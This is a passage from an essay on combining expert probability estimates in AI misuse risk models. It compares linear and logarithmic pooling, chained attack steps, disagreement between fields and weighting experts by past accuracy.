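The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead. Dividing each probability by the chance of failure gives odds of 0.053 and 0.667. Their natural logarithms are −2.94 and −0.41, which average −1.67. Exponentiating that average gives odds of 0.187, which correspond to a probability of 0.187 / 1.187, or about 0.16.

Logarithmic pooling is more sensitive than linear pooling to probabilities near 0 or 1. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), it combines forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5 into about 0.03, while linear pooling gives 0.25. The paper also cites studies in which logarithmic pooling did very well on real data, though the forecasters in those studies were not necessarily divided by field.

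The linear pool is suitable when the modeller thinks one camp is right but can't tell which. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.40, the chance that the next novice succeeds is 0.225. The logarithmic pool makes more sense if both camps have seen the same evidence and have misjudged its strength in opposite directions. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way to use the group's information. They prefer the logarithmic (or "geometric") pool when everyone has the same information and differs only in how they interpret it.

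Their argument concerns what happens when new evidence arrives. Suppose a novice gets a good progress report, and such reports are four times as common among novices who go on to succeed. Each camp's odds rise fourfold, so a probability of 0.05 becomes 0.17, one of 0.40 becomes 0.73, and their linear average is 0.45. If the modeller instead pools first, getting 0.225, and then updates, the result is 0.54. The logarithmic pool gives 0.43 in either order. As Dietrich and List point out, a rule that depends on the order lets someone influence the result by choosing when to disclose information.

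A modeller who thinks one camp is right can avoid this problem by updating the weights too. The optimistic camp expected good reports more often, so its weight should rise from 50% to 66%. The new average is then 0.54, the same result as pooling first.

The logarithmic pool has a different weakness, which is that its answer depends on how finely the organisers divide the outcomes. Suppose they split failure into bad plans and bad bench work:

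| | Succeeds | Fails at the bench | Never gets a workable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical camp | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Optimistic camp | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool | 0.225 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The logarithmic pool now gives success a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.16, although neither camp has changed its estimate of success. The camps disagree so strongly about why people fail that pooling lowers the probability of both kinds of failure. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result that no formula can avoid both this problem and the one with the order of updating.

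### Evidence that only one side has

Both pools can be wrong when the camps have different evidence. Suppose two experts know about the same 20 novices, one of whom succeeded. Each expert then watches ten more, five of whom succeed. Each has now seen six successes among 30 people and says 20%, so either pool gives 20%. That's right if they watched the same ten people, but if they watched different people, they have seen 11 successes among 40 between them, and the answer should be 27.5%.

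*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that averaging differing predictions with fixed weights gives an under-confident result. A common correction, called extremizing, pushes the pooled probability towards 0 or 1. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) gives cases in which less extremizing is needed as forecasters share more of their private information. A panel that has just exchanged evidence therefore needs less extremizing than one that answered by email.

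When experts have separate evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying their probabilities and rescaling them. The result then depends on the probabilities the experts held before seeing that evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, considers two experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If their evidence is independent and leaves nothing unknown, his method gives about 4%, because it counts each estimate as separate evidence against a catastrophe. This is equivalent to starting from a 50% chance, which is a strange starting point for a catastrophe. The logarithmic pool, which is for experts with the same evidence, would give 17%.

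When the evidence consists of counts, it's better to pool the counts than to combine the experts' estimates. If one expert saw 1 success in 20 trials and another saw 40 in 100, together they saw 41 in 120, or about 34%. If they instead saw 10 in 200 and 4 in 10, the total would be 14 in 210, or about 7%. In both cases the experts report 5% and 40%, so no formula that uses only those two numbers can be right both times.

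The experts may also have no evidence to merge, only two theories about what holds novices back. In that case, neither 0.225 nor 0.16 describes anyone's belief, and a trial would probably find something near 0.05 or near 0.40. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports that some statisticians defend the formulas' inconsistencies on the grounds that a pooled distribution isn't one person's belief and needn't behave like one. That seems fair, but it also means the modeller shouldn't present 0.16 as what experts think.

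### Averages in a chain

Pooling each node separately causes a larger error when the same camps disagree at several nodes. Suppose an attack has two successive steps, and each camp's probability for the first step equals its probability for the second given that the first succeeds.

| | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical camp | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Optimistic camp | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
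| Average at each node, then multiply | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.051 |
| Multiply within each camp, then average | | | 0.081 |

If one camp is right about both steps, 0.081 is the correct average. The 0.051 figure includes combinations that neither camp believes in, such as a hard first step and an easy second one. With five such steps, averaging the camps at each step gives about 0.0006, while multiplying through each camp's own estimates and then averaging the results gives about 0.005, almost nine times as much.

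Even if each camp thinks the steps are independent, the pooled model should link them. A success at the first step is evidence that the optimistic camp is right, so it raises the chance of success at the second from 0.225 to 0.081 / 0.225, or 0.36. Dietrich and List note that linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pooling all fail to preserve independence that every expert accepts, unless one expert gets all the weight. Here that failure gives the right answer, though some people count it as a flaw.

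Existing cyber models combine experts' estimates in different ways. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) merges the experts' opinions into a single distribution before entering it in its network. SaferAI's models instead choose one expert at random for each simulation run and use that expert's values for every node, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* explains. This keeps each expert's estimates together, but because every expert is equally likely to be chosen, the field with the most experts still gets the most weight.

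A modeller can fix this by adding the field as a shared variable, which affects every node:

1. Choose a field at random, using weights set in advance.
2. Choose one expert from that field.
3. Draw a value for every node from that expert's distributions.
4. Calculate the harm and record which field it came from.
5. Repeat many times, then report the results for each field as well as the total.

The third step uses whole distributions because an expert's best guess is usually the most likely value, not the average. An expert whose best guess is 5% may give enough weight to higher values to bring the average to 12.5%.

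One shared variable can account for the correlations that come from people's general outlook, which also saves work. Jackson and colleagues point out that ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations, and eliciting all of them from a panel is impractical.

The method requires each expert to estimate every node. If AI experts estimate the capability and biologists the outcome, as in sequential conditioning, nobody estimates the whole chain. The shared variable should then be an assumption, such as "most novices fail for lack of hands-on skill", and each expert should estimate their own nodes with and without it. An assumption may be the better choice even when every expert estimates every node, since people in the same field can belong to different camps.

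### When each field thinks its own step is hard

Each field might also think its own step is the harder one. Biologists may know so many ways to fail at the bench that they give that step a 0.05 chance of success, and assume that getting a good plan from an AI system is easier, at 0.40. Machine learning experts may give the plan 0.05 and the bench work 0.40. Multiplying the two steps gives 0.02 for each field, so the average of the products is also 0.02, but averaging the fields' estimates for each step before multiplying still gives 0.051. If each field is right about its own step, the true figure is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025.

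In this case, the modeller should give each field more weight on its own node. This works for successive steps, but it can fail for a list of mutually exclusive outcomes. Suppose the machine learning expert gives a novice a 0.2 chance of never getting a plan, a 0.5 chance of failing at the bench and a 0.3 chance of succeeding, while the biologist gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the machine learning expert gets 80% of the weight on plans, the biologist gets 80% on bench failures and they share the weight equally on success, the combined estimates are 0.26, 0.42 and 0.20, which add up to only 0.88. Dietrich and List explain that each expert's weight generally has to be the same for every event to rule this out.

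Pooling only the basic quantities, here the chance of getting a plan and the chance of success given a plan, and calculating everything else from them avoids this problem. This resembles the approach that Dietrich and List (2014) call premise-based in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two*. With the same 80% weights, the pooled values are 0.74 and 0.235, so the probability of success is their product, 0.17, and the probabilities of the three outcomes add up to 1.

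How to combine the estimates depends on why the fields disagree. If each field knows more about its own step, the modeller should weight the fields differently at each node. If a general belief about novices or AI affects all of a person's answers, the modeller should keep each field's answers together so that the belief carries through the whole chain.

### Finding out why the fields disagree

Before combining the estimates, it's worth checking that the split follows the fields. If three biologists all give lower estimates than three machine learning experts, that could easily be luck, since a perfect split in one direction or the other happens by chance one time in ten. With five on each side, it happens less than 1% of the time.

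A real split can have three causes, each with a different remedy:

| Why the fields disagree | How to tell | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| They read the question differently | They get different answers from the same made-up results | Reword the question and ask again |
| They know different facts | The gap closes when they exchange evidence | Exchange the evidence, then collect new estimates |
| They weigh the same facts differently | The gap remains after both of those | Keep both branches in the model and report them |

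The wording test comes first because experts who are answering different questions will only confuse each other by exchanging evidence. The organisers could invent a results sheet in which 100 novices enrol, 30 attempt the task, 12 succeed and four of those succeed at the first attempt. Each expert then calculates an answer to the question from these figures. One might write 12%, another 40% (12 of the 30 who tried) and a third 4%. Since the results are fixed, these differences can come only from the wording.

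For the second test, experts from the different fields exchange written lists of facts, as partners do in a paired session. Each expert then makes a new private estimate before seeing anyone else's.

Suppose the biologists start at 5% and the machine learning experts at 40%. Several biologists were thinking of first attempts, and after the question is reworded the biologists say 10%. After the exchange, the biologists say 12% and the machine learning experts 28%. Wording accounted for five points of the original 35-point gap and missing facts for 14, which leaves 16 that the organisers can't explain. At the start, a simple average gave 22.5% and pooling by the geometric mean of the odds gave 16%. Now they give 20% and 19%, so the choice of formula hardly matters for this node.

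The remaining gap may reflect how each side treats what is unknown. Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for an outcome, how strong it is against, and how much is unknown. He applies this to the groups in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, whose estimates of catastrophe were around 0.1% and 25%. In principle, both groups could agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is, and differ only on how strong the evidence against it is and how much is unknown. Lohn has no data to show that they do. But if a panel's answers followed this pattern, it would be a waste of time to keep arguing about the evidence for catastrophe.

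### The demand for a single number

One objection to keeping both branches is that decision makers need one number. A regulator has to decide whether a model exceeds a risk limit, and a company has to decide whether to release it. If the modeller reports two estimates that differ by a factor of 64, like 0.0025 and 0.16 in the two-step chain, someone who knows less about the subject will have to choose between them.

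But a decision often doesn't need a precise average. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and each success does $1 million of damage. The skeptical camp then expects $250,000 of damage a year and the optimistic camp (optimistic about the attackers' chances, that is) expects $16 million. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year would halve the damage. It saves $125,000 if the skeptics are right and $8 million if the others are. With w as the chance that the others are right, the safeguard pays for itself if

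8w + 0.125(1 − w) > 1

which means w has to be more than about 0.11. The decision maker only has to judge whether the optimistic camp has at least a one-in-nine chance of being right. That is much easier to answer, and easier to defend in public, than whether the risk is 5% or 8%.

The branches may also lead to the same decision. Jackson and colleagues note that two models with very different estimates of yearly damage can still rank interventions in the same order. They add that the kind of estimate needed depends on its use. Setting a risk limit may call for an upper-bound estimate, while a rough or low estimate may be enough for choosing between safeguards.

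When a rule requires a single number, the modeller should give the average over whole chains, $8.1 million in this example, and state both branches and their weights beside it. Nuclear studies likewise report a centre, body and range, even though a plant's designers eventually have to choose one level of shaking. If the modeller doesn't choose weights, the reader will, probably by picking the branch they already preferred.

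Lohn would go further and stop relying on probability alone. In his example, a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three hidden sides. The evidence supports a star with a strength of 1/6, a star is plausible to a degree of 4/6, and someone asked for a probability might say 1/3. The extra numbers show how much of an estimate rests on ignorance. But Lohn admits that the rules for combining them can give strange and varied results, and a regulator would still need to decide which of the three to compare with the limit.

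### Weighting by past accuracy

Weighting people's estimates by their track records would avoid the argument over which field deserves more weight. This has worked where feedback is plentiful. Jackson and colleagues describe a weather forecasting method that weights each model by its probable skill and produced well-calibrated forecasts with narrower ranges than the unweighted set of models. But weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, whereas there are very few scorable questions that need both AI and domain knowledge.

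A calculation shows how many questions might be enough. Suppose a well-calibrated expert's 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, and an overconfident expert's only 50% of the time. A modeller who keeps everyone whose ranges contain the truth on at least four of five questions will reject 26% of the well-calibrated experts and accept 19% of the overconfident ones. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, the modeller will reject 9% of the well-calibrated experts and accept 6% of the overconfident ones. These figures assume that the questions are independent, but the 12 about the novice trial were not.

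The wet-laboratory survey gives some idea of how weighting by accuracy would change a combined estimate. Parry and colleagues found that the 15 people who best predicted how novices would do in the trial gave a median of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. That difference is small compared with the disagreement among those 15, as the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

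A modeller who kept only those 15 would also have removed every virologist from a question about viruses, based on one trial. The combined estimate would then lose any knowledge of outbreaks that the virologists have and the others lack.

It may be better to correct a field's estimates than to ignore them. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) mentions an approach in which one person, a "supra Bayesian", treats the others' opinions as evidence. This person might notice that the virologists' odds for novices with only the internet were about six times too high. If virologists later gave 40% for a similar task without AI, dividing their odds by six would give about 10%. However, one trial is weak evidence for a correction factor, and virologists who had heard about the trial might already have lowered their estimates, in which case dividing by six would correct for the same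 error twice.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 guidance still lists advice on weighting experts as future work, although the agency has far more experience with elicitation than the AI field does. For AI nodes, giving each field equal weight seems the safest starting point, with an accuracy-weighted result reported alongside to show whether the choice of weights changes the estimate.

New results can shift the weights between camps. If a trial of 20 novices finds four successes, the weight on the camp that estimated 0.40 rises from 50% to 72%, because that result is more likely under its estimate than under the other camp's estimate of 0.05. With six successes, the weight would exceed 99%. Two extra successes make this much difference because the calculation treats each camp's estimate as exact. It should use the camps' full ranges instead, which would make the weights move more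 slowly.
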